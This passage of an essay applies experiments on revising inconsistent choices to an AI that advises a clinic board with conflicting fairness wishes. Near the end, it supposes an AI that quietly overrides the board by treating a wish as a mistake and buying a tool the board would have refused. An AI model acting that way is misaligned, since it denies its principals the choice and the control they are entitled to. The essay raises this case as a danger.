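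When a student had chosen differently under two descriptions, the researchers put both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also showed students pairs of choices that already matched. The 237 students who came to two sessions, a few weeks apart, made 46% of the mismatched pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of the matching ones. Over the two sessions, the share of mismatches fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

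The matching pairs show that people don't change their answers just because somebody asks about them, but not that people would reject a false claim that their choices conflict, because the screen correctly showed those choices as consistent.

Students may also have learned only to look consistent. To test this, the researchers compared each student's choices across the two sessions. The choices agreed 68.1% of the time before revision and 72.2% after. The increase is statistically significant, so revision seems to have moved students slightly closer to lasting preferences.

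Students who revised said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Explaining a conflict may likewise change the board's wishes, so an AI shouldn't assume that the board wanted the revised list all along.

The mismatches did not decline for one rule, which requires people to make the same choice at a given point whether or not they got there by turning down a safe investment. Students broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps some of them really care about what they gave up.

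### Why the results differ

The way researchers present a rule probably explains part of the disagreement. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people like an abstract rule because it is simple, and that it doesn't remind them why they might want to break it. Slovic and Tversky, and Humphrey and Kruse, described a particular choice and gave people who had followed independence a reason to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that an expert's argument can embarrass people into changing, whereas their own participants faced only a rule they had picked themselves. Both concerns seem reasonable, and an AI can address them by stating the rule, showing the particular case and giving the best reason on each side.

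The reversed rules may also have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. When Herweg and colleagues left them out, acceptance of the ordinary rules ranged from 40% for branch independence to 83% for stochastic dominance. But they also changed the pictures and the wording, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the reversed rules.

Bayle and colleagues think that complexity matters too. It is easy to see that a choice between two scanners shouldn't depend on a third that nobody wants. Seeing a violation of independence is harder, because a person has to work out what happens when two bets are each mixed with a third bet. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 41% to 49% of violations unchanged for the three rules that involve such mixing, and 13% to 19% for the other three.

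### When people leave a violation alone

A person who changes nothing may still not see the violation, or may understand it and reject the rule. An AI needs to know which, because someone who rejects the rule has answered its question, while someone who doesn't see the violation needs a better explanation. Bayle and colleagues offer both interpretations of the results for independence in the same paper.

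There is good evidence that some people knowingly reject a rule. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study left a mismatch alone, they said in 57% of cases that the two situations were different enough to justify it. In a 2017 experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, Vincent Eli taught people three rules: independence, one based on Allais's argument, and one opposed to both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made Allais's choices.

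Violations of stochastic dominance look more like a failure to see the problem. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90% of participants accepted this rule, more than accepted any other, yet people left almost half of their violations of it unchanged. When Herweg and colleagues gave 112 other people the same kinds of bets with the prizes listed in order of size, nobody broke the rule. However, the simpler list also hid which prizes would come up together, which removed the reason for regret. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who had understood the instructions better were less likely to leave a violation of independence standing than to drop the rule.

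Other people probably left violations alone because they were tired. In one version of the laboratory experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule. They left 33% of violations alone the first time a rule came up for revision and 65% the last time. Some people also have no firm preference to report. Some of Benjamin and colleagues' students chose between options in a cycle and then declined to rank them. Their most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred.

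An AI can tell these cases apart by testing whether the person understands the inconsistency before asking for a decision. For example, it could show the board member with the scanner rule two new pairs of choices and ask which pair breaks his rule. If he picks the right one, explains why and still keeps his original choices, the AI should accept that he has decided. If he picks the wrong one, the AI can infer little about what he wants from his refusal to change.

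### Which side gives way

Savage and Allais could agree on the algebra and still disagree about what to do, and the same is true at the clinic. Verifying the conflict doesn't show which wish to give up, so a member can understand the proof and still refuse to give up wish 1.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's final screen is a useful model for asking people about an inconsistency. In their example, a person chooses a 20% chance of $10 from a list that also contains a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 bet is missing, the same person chooses the 40% chance of $6. The screen shows both choices next to the rule about irrelevant alternatives, with a note that the rule would have led to a different result but no statement that the person made a mistake. The person can then change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it is.

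Suppose the clinic's board has provisionally picked the tool that flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups. This tool meets wishes 2 and 3 but not wish 1. The board can give the same four answers.

| Answer | What the board does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the choice | Keeps all its wishes and looks for a tool that meets wish 1 | The new tool fails wish 2, wish 3 or both |
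| Drop the rule | Gives up wish 1 and keeps the tool | The conflict ends |
| Do both | Gives up wish 2, for example, and looks for a tool that meets wishes 1 and 3 | The conflict ends |
| Leave it | Keeps the list and the tool | The tool still fails wish 1, but the board knows it |

In the experiments, people could always resolve a conflict by changing their choice, because at least one choice fitted the rule. The board can't do this, because every available tool conflicts with at least one of the three wishes. The AI should say so on the screen, or the board may spend months looking at other tools.

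The board also needs a fifth answer, that the AI is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants didn't need one because a simple program had compared their choices with the rule. An AI may have misread a wish or relied on a false premise, and the other four answers only make sense if the conflict is real. If a member picks this answer, the AI should go back to the disputed statement or step before asking anyone to give something up.

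Small details can make the screen less neutral. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who did nothing kept their original choices, so leaving a conflict alone took no effort. Their online version required everyone to answer, and a board should do the same, so that members leave a conflict standing only if they choose to. Benjamin and colleagues regret having told students that they chose one option in one question "but" another in the next. They recommend "and" instead, because "but" hints at an error. They also worry that giving an option the same label on both screens suggested that the choices should match.

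### Reasons to leave a conflict standing

Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a rule and a particular choice can conflict without either being wrong in general. A person should sometimes follow the rule and sometimes the choice, so she need not give up either. The clinic's two principles about patients who refuse treatment may be like this. The board could keep both and discuss each case in which they occasionally conflict. Ranking the principles in advance would spare the board those discussions but might give the wrong answer for a patient nobody had anticipated.

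Keeping a conflict may also be less trouble than resolving it. The board member whose preferences among three scanners form a cycle loses money only if somebody offers her the right series of swaps. If the clinic is about to buy scanner X for other reasons, she can leave her preferences as they are. A person who doesn't yet know what she prefers may do better to wait than to make up an answer because a screen requires one.

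These reasons are weaker when someone has to act soon. If the board leaves the conflict between its fairness wishes unresolved and asks the AI to order a tool anyway, the AI will be choosing which wish goes unmet. The board would also find it hard to explain to patients in group B why half of their positive results are wrong when its policy promises otherwise.

### What an AI may do in the meantime

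In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people resolved conflicts with independence by changing their choices in only about a third of cases. An AI that always sided with the rule would therefore often go against what people decide for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck do give some support to an AI working out which side of a conflict is the mistake and acting on the other. They suggest that if a person wants her choices to follow independence, an adviser might make her better off by giving her something she would not have picked herself.

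More elaborate methods don't solve the problem. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to detect choices that a person could improve on by her own standards, with more than 4,000 participants. The first is to check whether she misunderstood the options, the second is to ask her how confident she is, and the third is to look for the same pattern in a similar task without risk, where it is plainly an error.

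The methods contradicted each other. Judging by the tasks without risk, people who avoid small gambles are making a mistake, but judging by confidence, the mistake is accepting them. Checking for misunderstandings was more reliable but missed a substantial share of the plain errors. Low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure their bet would pay off. So if a board member says she isn't sure about wish 3, the AI can't treat that as permission to drop it.

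Bernheim and colleagues also argue that labelling a sound choice as improvable is worse than missing a bad one, and that anyone who wants to overrule people's free choices needs strong evidence. They are writing about government policy, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to an AI that works for the people whose choices it judges. If the AI misses a mistake, the board gets what it asked for and can still change its mind, whereas an AI that wrongly treats a wish as a mistake may quietly buy a tool that the board would have refused.

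While the board members decide, the AI can do the work that doesn't depend on their decision. It can rule out tools that take longer than a day, ask manufacturers for error rates in each group, and calculate how far each remaining tool falls short of each fairness wish. Before it acts, it should say which wish the action would break, and it should get the board's agreement before doing anything hard to undo.

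The AI should also be careful about raising the conflict again. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study became more consistent with each round of questions, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised less as they grew tired. A board that hears about the same conflict every week may give up a wish just to end the discussion. New information, such as a change in the patient records, is a good reason to ask again, and so is an approaching deadline. If the clinic has to buy a tool before the board has decided, the AI can ask which wish to set aside for this purchase only and leave the list unchanged.
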